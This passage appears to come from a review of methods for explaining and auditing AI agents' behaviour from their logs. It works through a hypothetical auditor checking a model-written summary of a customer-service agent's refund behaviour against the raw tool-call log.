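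The survey probably understates the work on explanation, because its search terms included "anomaly detection" and "failure diagnosis" but not "explanation". For example, the system by Vineis and colleagues that attaches evidence to each statement about an agent's run isn't among the 90. Still, the emphasis on faults makes sense, because researchers can check a diagnosis against the failed run, but they have to build a test before they can check an account of an ordinary run.

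Repairing an agent can provide a test of this kind. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (David, Mulian and colleagues, 2026) compares the texts that an agent wrote in successful and failed runs, uses a decision tree to find the features that separate them, and has a language model turn these features into corrections to the agent's instructions. If the tree can't separate the runs well enough, the system changes nothing. On GAIA, a set of research tasks, the corrections raised accuracy on new tasks by 5.2 percentage points. An improvement shows that a correction was useful, but the diagnosis behind it may still be wrong, because an instruction to work more carefully might help whatever the original problem was.

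### What an auditor could use

Suppose a company's auditor receives this account of a customer-service agent, which a language model wrote from an automaton: "The agent looks up the order before it issues a refund. It does this to check that the customer qualifies. It never issues a refund without a lookup, and it is more careful than the model it replaced."

The first sentence may well be true, but the auditor should check it in the log. If every tool call leads to the same "result" state, the automaton can't show which lookup came before which refund. The log also includes the arguments of each call, so the auditor can confirm that the agent looked up the same order it refunded.

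The claim about purpose needs an experiment, such as giving the agent orders that don't qualify and seeing whether it refuses the refund.

A claim that the agent "never" does something depends on the number of runs and on what the analyst deleted. An auditor may be looking for a single refund without a lookup among thousands of runs, but the third step of the automaton method can remove its transition as a one-off. The auditor therefore needs the unfiltered log, and should read "never" as "not in these runs". The log also may not show whether the agent was authorised to issue the refund. Wang and colleagues found that logging systems record permissions and reasons less consistently than operations.

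To compare the agent with its predecessor, the auditor needs separate logs of both models on the same tasks. The auditor could then find that one model looks up orders more often, but calling it "more careful" would be an interpretation.

The agent may have stated its reason in a message, such as "I will check whether this order is eligible". The automaton reduces that message to "assistant: text", but the auditor can find the original in the log and quote it. The message shows what the agent wrote before the refund, but how the agent handles orders that don't qualify is still the better test of whether the check affects its decision.
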